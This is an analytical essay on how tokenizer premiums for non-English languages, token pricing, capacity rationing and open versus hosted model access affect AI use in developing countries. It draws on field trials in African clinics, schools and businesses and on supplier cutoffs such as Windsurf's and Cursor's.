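According to *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), a premium of 2 means that the same content costs twice as much and takes up twice as much of the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The answer also takes longer to arrive.

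Two studies from 2023 first measured the problem across many languages. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and showed that charging by the character instead of the token would not remove the disparity. Ahia and colleagues calculated the effect on API bills and found that speakers of the languages with the most fragmented text paid more and also tended to get worse results.

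Tokenizers have improved since then, but unevenly. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared 124 translations of the same news articles, using the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models. The median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, had a premium of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 with Mistral's. Chinese took 5% fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's. Differences this large between tokenizers show that the premium depends more on the developer's choices than on the language.

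Arimbur and colleagues found the same in India. The premium for Hindi fell from 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 with GPT-4o's. For Odia it fell from 12.5 to 5.0, but for Santali in its own script it rose slightly, to 13.7. Yoruba is written in the Latin alphabet, yet it had the highest premium of the languages tested with GPT-4o in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026).

Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for a customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month. Each conversation in English has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the 80 million tokens of input cost $200 and the 40 million of output cost $400. The total is $600 in English and about $3,000 in Odia. The table converts their results from rupees to dollars and adds two cheaper models, one from DeepSeek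 and one from the Indian company Sarvam AI.

| Language | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Flash (peak hours) | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $600 | $72 | $38 |
| Hindi | $944 | $202 | $50 |
| Bengali | $1,031 | $146 | $47 |
| Odia | $3,004 | $401 | $54 |

The example assumes that the customer gets replies in the same language and that conversations resemble the test sentences. If the company also sends the model a long set of English instructions with every request, those instructions cost the same whatever language the customer uses, so the gap shrinks.

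For an Odia business, the choice of model affects the bill even more than the choice of language. Switching from GPT-4o to Sarvam's model would cut the bill by 98%, while serving customers in English would cut it by 80%. Arimbur and colleagues didn't test whether the cheaper model would answer as well. Sarvam publishes this model's weights, so an efficient tokenizer doesn't depend on keeping weights secret.

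Prices per token can mislead even in English. Serval found that the newest Claude tokenizer split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while the others split it into 52,000 to 54,000. If Claude and a rival charged the same price per token, processing that text with Claude would cost about 60% more.

The premium can also grow during long tasks. AI agents often send the whole history of their work back to the model at every step, so their prompts grow, and some providers charge more for long prompts. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation with that model, an agent working in French reached the higher price at step 29 and one working in English reached it at step 41. Between those steps, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

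People also use AI less when it is bad at their language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, had lower use even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft's example of improvement is Japan, where the share of people using AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a general knowledge test. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points, and GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese on a harder version. The models' better Japanese probably helped, but new government policies took effect over the same period, and Japan already had the wealth and internet access that Malawi lacks.

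### Cheaper every year, except at the top

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of getting a given test score from a model was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the test. If prices keep falling at even the slowest of these rates, almost anything a model can do today will soon be affordable nearly everywhere that people are online.

Leicht argues in the essay *Cut Off* that falling prices will make the abilities of Claude Mythos cheap within a year or so but won't make its successor any cheaper, and that the price of the most advanced abilities has been rising for years. The evidence on token prices is more mixed. GPT-5 costs half as much per input token as the older GPT-4o and the same per output token. But GPT-5 reasons in writing before it answers, and OpenAI bills for that text, so a single answer can still cost more. The top subscriptions have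 clearly become more expensive. OpenAI introduced a $200 monthly plan in December 2024, and a year of it costs more than twice the $1,145 income.

Suppose a firm's work would cost $100 a month with the best model and the firm can spend $5. If the price of that ability falls tenfold each year, the firm can afford it after about 16 months, or after 33 months if the price falls only threefold each year. Open models trail closed ones by about three months, so price can delay a poor user's access for longer than the withholding of weights does.

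How much this delay matters depends on the work. Once a model can reliably tell a nurse the correct dose for an 11-kilogram child, the nurse gains little from a better one. A bank defending itself against hackers, however, needs a model about as good as theirs. Leicht assumes that most important uses are like the bank's and that users must have the best AI to compete. That seems right for security and perhaps for software, but a lot of what poor countries want from AI is more like the nurse's question. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* takes this view and recommends cheap, task-specific "small AI" in local languages for developing economies.

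### Who is served when capacity runs short

A company that hosts a model needs chips for every answer, whereas a software company can sell more copies of a program at almost no cost. When the chips are busy, serving one customer means making another wait. Leicht reports that leading developers have repeatedly run short of chips and cut back what they offered, and that Anthropic sought spare capacity at other companies' data centers, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

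Providers can ration access by lowering the limits on free accounts, charging more at busy times or giving priority to customers with large contracts. All of these methods favor customers who can pay more or wait longer. DeepSeek, for example, charges half price outside peak hours, which suits a school system that wants textbooks translated overnight but doesn't help the nurse, who can't put off seeing a sick child until then. Language premiums add to the strain on capacity, because a conversation in Odia uses more of it than the same conversation in English. The provider absorbs the extra cost if the free version limits the number of messages, but Odia speakers get fewer answers if it limits tokens.

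Leicht expects governments to affect the order in which users get access too. In that forecast, a new model goes first to the US national security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American companies, and then to firms that pass thorough identity checks. Everyone else gets it months later, through restricted products and with too few tokens to make full use of it. Leicht also thinks American firms might get first claim on American-made tokens, just as an earlier proposal in Congress would have given them first claim on American chips.

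AI companies have already restricted access to some models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release, and OpenAI then did something similar with its own hacking model through a program called Daybreak. Both companies cited security, so these cases don't show how they would divide scarce capacity among ordinary customers. But commercial incentives favor rich countries, where most of the highest-paying customers are. A clinic that wants a firmer claim to capacity would need someone to negotiate guaranteed supply on its behalf.

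### Regional prices, subsidies and better tokenizers

Charging less in poorer countries is the obvious remedy. Netflix and Microsoft do it out of self-interest, because a customer who pays $3 is worth more to them than one who pays nothing. AI companies have less room to do the same, because each answer costs them money to produce. When capacity is short, serving a discounted customer also means giving up what someone else would have paid for those chips.

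Providers' losses make discounts harder to sustain. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Much of OpenAI's spending goes to research and training rather than to answering customers, so the loss doesn't prove that each answer costs more than it earns. Still, Dennis and colleagues suspect that AI companies are already holding prices down to win users. If so, investors are partly subsidizing today's prices for now, and a country that builds its health service around those prices should expect some to rise.

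Resale is the other difficulty. If tokens cost a fifth as much in India as in California, someone will buy them in India and sell them in California. Dennis and colleagues point out that customers can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Requiring a local payment method is a better check than looking at internet addresses, and a cap on monthly use makes each cheap account less valuable to a reseller. Both measures work reasonably well for a chat subscription used by one person, but badly for an API, whose legitimate customers may have thousands of users and need a lot of capacity. The Indian plan therefore helps a student more than it helps the company that makes the nurse's app.

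Public subsidies could reach that company. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. The cost depends heavily on how the donor pays. Standard $20-a-month subscriptions for a million health workers would cost $240 million a year. Paying instead for the tokens used in an app, at ten questions a day with GPT-4.1 mini, would cost about $2.5 million in English and about $12 million in Odia. A donor could also limit the money to one approved use, which leaves little to resell. Data plans for the same million people might cost $70 million, so a donor who paid only for AI would cover the smallest part of the bill.

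Governments that want to promote their own companies can offer export finance, usually loans or guarantees that help foreign buyers pay. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million for AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023, a small amount for almost four years, according to Dennis and colleagues. Loans make more sense for data centers and cables, which keep working while the buyer repays, than for tokens, which a clinic would still be paying off years after using them. Export finance also ties the buyer to suppliers from the exporter's country.

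Companies already have strong reasons to make inference cheaper, which would help everyone who pays by the token, but they have weaker reasons to fix tokenizers for languages whose speakers spend little. The fix looks fairly easy if the developer makes it early. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English, and increasing the French share from nothing to 25% reduced the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going further gained little for French and made English less efficient. A vocabulary that must cover a hundred languages involves harder trade-offs, but Sarvam kept the premium at 2.5 or below for all 25 combinations of Indian language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

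Customers can't change a hosted model's tokenizer, because a model learns its weights for one particular set of tokens. Changing it after training is hard even for someone who has the weights. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and the model would have needed further training to use the new tokens.

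## What users gain, and what only the weights allow

The case for hosted access assumes that people benefit from cheap tokens, and that using a capable model is worth more to a country than owning or building one. Researchers have begun to test the first assumption with field trials in African clinics, schools and small businesses. Students have gained the most so far, business owners have had mixed results, and any benefit to patients has been hard to find.

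### Clinics in Nairobi and Kano

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool much like the nurse's app. The tool, AI Consult, is part of the electronic patient record. As a clinician fills in the record, AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, over an API to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The advice comes back with a green, yellow or red signal showing how serious any problem is, and the clinician can follow or ignore it.

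In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and followed them for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have a missed diagnosis.

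Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and a later calculation suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

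The clinicians' notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. Penda's patients also spent about 15 cents less each on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. (That is far more than a single short question costs, because the software consults the model throughout the visit.)

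Clinicians often did not follow good advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% in full. The advice may sometimes have mattered a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with catching a possible heart defect in an infant who would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are too rare to show up in a trial of this size.

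Better notes don't necessarily mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one led to the other at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In 660 visits, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patients. For 491 of the visits, the physician also rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

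The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's advice led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

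One reason is that the model had only what the health worker had written, so it couldn't take into account a symptom the worker hadn't asked about. When the researchers supplied the symptoms the physician had recorded, the advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physician's. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

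The Kano study is limited because it measured plans rather than recoveries and treated one physician's judgment as the standard. Still, it weakens the case that the better notes in Nairobi reflect better care. It also matters for the nurse with the 11-kilogram child, because a model can calculate a dose from a weight but can't detect that the child has something other than malaria unless someone examines the child and types in the findings.

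### Schools in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Results from schools are more encouraging. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. Teachers used it in two of the four weekly math lessons for eight weeks.

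Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. About a fifth of the enrolled students are missing from the analysis, according to figures in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which could distort the result if different kinds of students dropped out of the two groups. Google was evaluating its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and give the tests.

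Students who were already good at math gained the most. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. A student one standard deviation above average would therefore have gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below average about 0.06.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English program for first-year senior secondary students in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery selected participants from the 52% of eligible students who were interested. Participants worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied an opening prompt and kept the students on task.

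The selected students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That test favored people who had just spent six weeks using a chatbot, so the English results are more informative. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on the English questions and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam, which covered the whole year. Girls, stronger students and better-off students gained more than others.

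De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and Google gives a similar figure for Sierra Leone. These numbers partly reflect how little students in poorer countries usually learn in a year. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of sessions could add between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations, but this assumes that later sessions would help as much as earlier ones.

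It isn't clear how much of the gain required a large language model. De Simone and colleagues cite an earlier after-school program in India where students used conventional tutoring software for four and a half months and gained 0.37 standard deviations in math and 0.23 in Hindi. Scores from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the similar gains suggest that organized practice at the right level produces much of the improvement. The chatbot's advantage may be that it was free and needed no prepared bank of questions.

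### Business and farming advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested a GPT-4 adviser that Kenyan business owners could consult on WhatsApp. The 640 participants owned farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. Half received the adviser and half business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then surveyed them about their revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

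On average, the adviser had no clear effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they put into practice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by some of the study's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference mainly to the owners' judgment. Health workers in Kano also struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

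The evidence on farmers is mostly about whether they like the service. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, a 2026 account of five pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, reports high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers. That is little evidence of better harvests, since the health workers in Kano were satisfied too. A trial planned for 600 Kenyan villages, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, is meant to measure how an advice app called Farmer.Chat affects yields and household income.

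### How much of the gain came from the model

The trials differ in what people received along with the model.

| Trial | What came with the model | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, clinics in Kenya | Nothing new, since both groups had the same records system and supervision | Clinicians without the tool | No clear change in treatment failures |
| Abaluck and colleagues, clinics in Nigeria | Instructions to treat the advice as fallible | The same workers' plans before the advice | Little or no improvement, according to physicians who saw the patients |
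| Otis and colleagues, businesses in Kenya | Little beyond the WhatsApp service | Owners with printed-style business guides | No clear average effect |
| Google, schools in Sierra Leone | Shared devices, work in pairs and structured lessons | Ordinary math lessons | 0.26 standard deviations in math |
| De Simone and colleagues, schools in Nigeria | Up to 18 hours of guided after-school study | Applicants who lost the lottery | 0.23 standard deviations in English |

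The first three trials come closest to isolating the model's contribution, and they found the smallest average effects. The two trials that found clear gains tested the model together with other changes. Google gave the teachers in both groups the same training, so extra training can't explain the result, but the devices and the new lesson plan might explain some of it. Google describes the program as "not a technological fix" and calls the teachers' work essential.

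The model may still have contributed to the students' gains, because schools and clinics are different and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement. But the comparison suggests that access is worth more when someone organizes its use. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, reaches a similar conclusion and reports little evidence on whether students remember what they learned. Short written guidance may not be enough. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes one trial in which guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use barely raised them, but also one at the University of Nottingham in which neither helped.

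Newer trials separate these ingredients better. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* describes a trial in Tanzania that randomly assigned people to receive digital training, an AI adviser they could phone, both or neither. Comparing the four groups should show whether the adviser works without the training. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, Abate and colleagues (2026) plan to vary the role of government farm advisers across 317 villages. They will train some advisers to use Farmer.Chat, and will both train others and encourage them to introduce it to farmers. By contrast, the charity GiveDirectly offered a ChatGPT-based chatbot in Rwanda alongside cash transfers of about $1,000, so its pilot can't separate the value of the advice from that of the money.

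The people who gained least were mostly those already behind: weaker math students in Sierra Leone, poorer students in Benin City and struggling business owners in Kenya, who may have lost money. The trials included almost no one without electricity, a phone or a school computer lab. Hosted access could therefore improve a country's average outcomes while widening the gaps within it.

The trials also can't show what hosted AI does for national growth. Suppose the adviser helps one tailor take $100 of business from another. If the second tailor isn't in the trial, the researchers record a gain of $100, and if they're in the comparison group, the gap between the groups grows by $200. Either way, the country is no richer. A trial that lasts a few months also misses the higher wages that better-taught students might earn in ten years, the jobs that AI might replace and the profits that go to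 a provider abroad.

Forecasts fill this gap, but they are much weaker evidence. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites projections that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only 8% of the benefits going to Africa, Oceania and the poorer parts of Asia combined. The field trials can't confirm or refute such projections.

### What an API user can't do

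An API customer can study the model's answers but not the calculations that produce them. Agweyu and colleagues note that models learn mostly from rich countries' medical records and may fit African diseases and clinics poorly. A Kenyan researcher could test this over the API by changing details in thousands of invented patient notes and comparing the advice. With the weights, the researcher could also record the model's internal numbers as it processes a note, then alter some to see which affect the diagnosis. Neither method would reveal what was in the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private too.

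API customers also can't guarantee that a model will stay the same. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone, so the 0.26 result reflects the use of both models. Google accepted this because ordinary classrooms would also get the update. Penda chose a particular release of GPT-4o, which is better for research, but anyone who wants to repeat the trial in rural clinics in 2028 can do so only if OpenAI still offers that release. Solaiman and colleagues count a permanently fixed version among the main benefits of running a model locally, though for a clinic the drawback is that a fixed version also keeps its mistakes.

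A hosted model can't be used offline. Power cuts and lost connections interrupted the sessions in Benin City, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, according to an essay from Brookings, an American research institute. A clinic with the weights could run a small model on a battery-powered laptop. Solaiman and colleagues cite a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion weights that fits on a personal computer, whereas the full model needs a server that costs more than a quarter of a million dollars. For most rural clinics, the practical choice is between a strong hosted model that is sometimes unavailable and a weaker one that works during outages.

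Customers can partly adapt a model to a local language over an API. Any customer can add a glossary, sample translations or local farming guides to each request, and some providers also let customers fine-tune the model. But teaching a model a language it barely knows may require a new tokenizer and much longer training on large amounts of text, and that requires access to the weights.

Other parts of a service, however, can limit its quality more than the model does. In the farming pilots in Kenya and Bihar, the software turns a farmer's speech into text, translates it, consults the model, translates the answer back and reads it aloud. The pilots' developers found that speech recognition and translation for less common languages lowered the quality of the whole service. They also struggled to get spoken answers back within five seconds, even after moving some of the system into the country.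 A local team could improve the speech and translation steps without access to the weights of the model that gives the advice.

### Fine-tuning a closed model or running an open one

If Penda wanted a model that wrote better advice for Kenyan clinics, it could fine-tune a closed model through the API, if the provider allowed it. Penda would need few engineers and no chips of its own. But it couldn't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere, and it would have to repeat the work on a new model when the provider retired the old one.

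With an open model, Penda would own the result and could change anything it liked. The cost depends a lot on the model's size. Solaiman and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so Penda would need 41 of them, which cost about $1 million in total at early 2025 prices. It could also rent the chips for a few days. Methods that leave most of the weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers need far less memory, but they sometimes reduce quality.

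Penda would then have to run the model. The Llama model needs eight chips, which cost $200,000 in total. Penda paid 4 cents per patient for GPT-4o, so the same money would cover five million consultations. A smaller open model would change this calculation, and so would paying another company to host an open model. With outside hosting, Penda would keep most of the freedom to adapt the model without buying the chips, but it would again depend on a connection and a supplier.

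Few African developers can afford even the smaller versions of this. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions. Only 1% had on-site access to the graphics chips used for AI, and another 4% paid to use them in the cloud. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or relied on free online tools with tight limits.

### Participation and consumption

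Many researchers and officials in developing countries object to only consuming AI that other people make. CSIS reports a fear of "digital colonialism" if these countries can't adapt existing models or build their own. Part of the objection is economic, since skills and profits accumulate where the development happens. It also concerns who decides what a model should do, for example when it advises a pregnant teenager in a country where abortion is illegal.

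The Brookings essay applies the same argument to AI safety research. Developers in a few countries decide which parts of a model to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African AI alignment researcher, described meeting skepticism when requesting access to models. The essay also warns that open weights don't end this dependence, because a developer can stop publishing them. It names OpenAI and the French company Mistral as firms that retreated from openness. It proposes shared computing for African researchers and teams that test models in African languages. These teams could offer developers their expertise in return for access.

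The usual reply is that most people, like the nurse, need a service and not the weights. CSIS points out that governments could instead spend the money for chips on debt or on public services with more immediate benefits. Countries can also take part in AI without the weights. Penda and its software supplier worked out how AI Consult fits into a visit and wrote the instructions that tie it to Kenyan treatment guidelines. Teachers in Sierra Leone wrote their own Gemini lessons. If organization matters as much as access, as the trials suggest, this is some of the most valuable work to do locally.

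This reply is convincing for individual users but less so for countries, because a few people with the weights can do work that benefits millions who don't have them. If ten engineers in Kano made a model much better at Hausa, every health worker in northern Nigeria could use the result through an app. Counting the people who want to download a model therefore underestimates the value of the weights.

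The ten engineers may not need the weights of the best closed model, though. The trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and open models now trail the closed leaders by only about three months, so the engineers could start from a downloadable model at least as capable overall as GPT-4o. They would lack chips, and perhaps enough written and recorded Hausa. Withholding the newest weights sets them back fairly little as long as other developers keep publishing theirs. An agreement to stop publishing strong models would set them back much more, and hosted access would make up for it only if providers let them change the models far more deeply than fine-tuning does.

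## Small firms that build on a hosted model

The company behind the nurse's app might have five employees, and because it uses an API, none of them needs to know how to train a model. The company pays nothing for training, owns no chips that sit idle at night, and owes only a few dollars for a month when nurses ask few questions. When the provider releases a better model, the company can often start using it by changing one line of code. Building a model can cost far more. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, spent a reported $40 million on one, according to Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*.

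Small firms use AI less than large ones, even though such low starting costs should help them more. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that in 2024 about 41% of large EU firms used some form of AI, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Firms of all sizes could buy access to hosted models, so a lack of chips explains little of the gap. A more likely cause is that small firms have fewer people who can work out what to use AI for.

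Startups are an exception. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) estimates that about half the companies in two recent groups funded by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, were building AI applications, mostly on other companies' models.

### When a firm should run its own model

A firm that doesn't want to pay by the token can download an open-weight model and run it itself. If this costs H dollars a month and an API costs p dollars per million tokens, running the model is cheaper when the firm uses more than H/p million tokens a month. If the machines cost $15,000 a month and the API costs $3 per million tokens, the firm breaks even at 5 billion tokens a month. The customer service chatbot in the earlier comparison of languages used 1,200 tokens per conversation in English, so it would need about 4.2 million conversations a month to break even.

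The table repeats the calculation with actual prices and the chatbot's mix of two tokens read for every one written, but the $15,000 is still only an illustration. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the Claude prices, which are from November 2026. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives only the July price of written tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Tokens read normally cost less, so the true break-even is higher than the table shows.

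| API | Average price per million tokens | Break-even per month | Conversations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $18.67 | 0.8 billion tokens | 670,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.33 | 1.6 billion tokens | 1.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Under $0.87 | Over 17 billion tokens | Over 14 million |

The DeepSeek row is the fairest comparison because it shows the API price of a model that the firm could also download. Using the Claude rows mixes the question of who should run the model with how good it needs to be. A firm that is happy with an open model can usually buy access by the token from a company whose machines are busier than its own would be.

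The formula leaves out staff costs. If half an engineer's time costs another $7,500 a month, the break-even at $3 rises from 5 billion tokens to 7.5 billion.

The break-even calculation also assumes that the machines can process that many tokens. Suppose they could process 10 billion tokens a month running nonstop, but customers send requests only during 50 office hours a week. The machines are then in use for 30% of the week and process at most 3 billion tokens, so each million costs $5 even before the firm pays an engineer. The firm never breaks even if the API charges $3 per million. More customers don't help, because they send requests during the same hours and the firm has to rent more machines. It would need other work for the machines at night, such as summarizing old cases.

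Differences in quality can matter more than either. The chatbot's 100,000 monthly conversations would cost $2,240 with Fable 5.2. If a cheaper model sent one more conversation in every hundred to a human, at $4 each, it would add $4,000 a month in staff costs. A cheaper model isn't always worse, though. The food delivery company DoorDash gives simpler coding tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, and DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said this improved quality and lowered costs.

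Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. But Franzen reports that on a test of whether code is good enough to add to real projects, Fable averaged $6.72 a task at one setting, while Opus scored nearly the same at its highest setting and averaged $12.82. At its highest setting, Fable averaged $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the setting below. A firm has to measure these costs on its own tasks.

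### Prices, retired models and limits

A small firm that builds on an API accepts that its supplier can change the product. List prices have mostly fallen. Anthropic, for example, cut the price of its best models by 20% in November 2026. The greater risk may be a change in how the provider bills. Startmag, an Italian news site, relays a CNBC report that several OpenAI and Anthropic business services switched from flat fees to charging by use, which raised many customers' costs.

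One release can also help some customers and hurt others. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut its charge for rereading recently processed text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *Two Meters* that this helped API customers, who pay by the token. Some flat-fee subscribers complained on Reddit that the new model used up their allowance for a five-hour period in as little as 15 to 20 minutes, but these complaints don't show how common the problem was.

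Providers also retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, down from at least six months in an older version of the policy. Requests to a retired model return an error. Make, a service for automating office work, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any process still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail once those models were retired. A shop owner who had set up such a process a year earlier might not have known which model it used.

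A provider can also change a model without retiring it. In May 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* raised the possibility that Anthropic had made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse in order to save computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold. The shortage was real, but its link to Claude Code's behavior is only suspected. The best customers can do is run the same test questions every week and compare the answers.

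Rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, cause trouble when demand jumps. If a health ministry recommends the nurse's app on the radio, the company may reach its cap that afternoon. Providers usually raise the cap for customers with a record of spending, which a new company doesn't have.

Leading providers' terms also restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. A ban on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is easy to understand when the customer is a rival AI laboratory, but harder to apply when a small firm wants to use a few thousand of the hosted model's answers to train a cheap model that sorts its own support requests. The firm may need a lawyer to find out whether that counts as competition, and the provider can close its account in the meantime.

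### Windsurf and Cursor

Suppliers have cut off two makers of coding tools after takeover deals involving a rival. Windsurf's assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, and the company had annualized revenue of $100 million by April 2025. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. About a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would stop supplying nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity Windsurf bought directly.

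According to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), issued before Cognition bought the company, Windsurf then looked for capacity at other companies that host Claude and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also stopped providing the affected models to free users unless they supplied a key from their own Anthropic account. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that some users left for competitors.

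Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic also cut Windsurf's access because Windsurf competes with its Claude Code.

Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of the company in July. Two days after the press reported that sale, Windsurf announced that its paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor to Claude Code, it would have had little reason to supply Windsurf after the maker of another competing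 agent bought it.

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, had a similar problem after SpaceX bought it in 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which competes with OpenAI. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, proposed November 12 as the shutoff date, and said it would not supply any new models before then.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI chose to cancel its contract with Cursor because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, as Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, so the concern had some basis. But OpenAI also sells a coding agent, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership,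 and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract permitted.

Cursor was better prepared than Windsurf had been because it already offered its own model, Composer 2. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that users with their own OpenAI keys could keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor, though some of Cursor's most convenient features would not work that way.

Neither company was a typical small firm. A five-person company is much less likely to worry OpenAI or Anthropic, but also less likely to have a negotiated contract with 76 days' notice. The cases matter most to founders who hope to sell their company, because access to the model behind the product may not transfer to the buyer.

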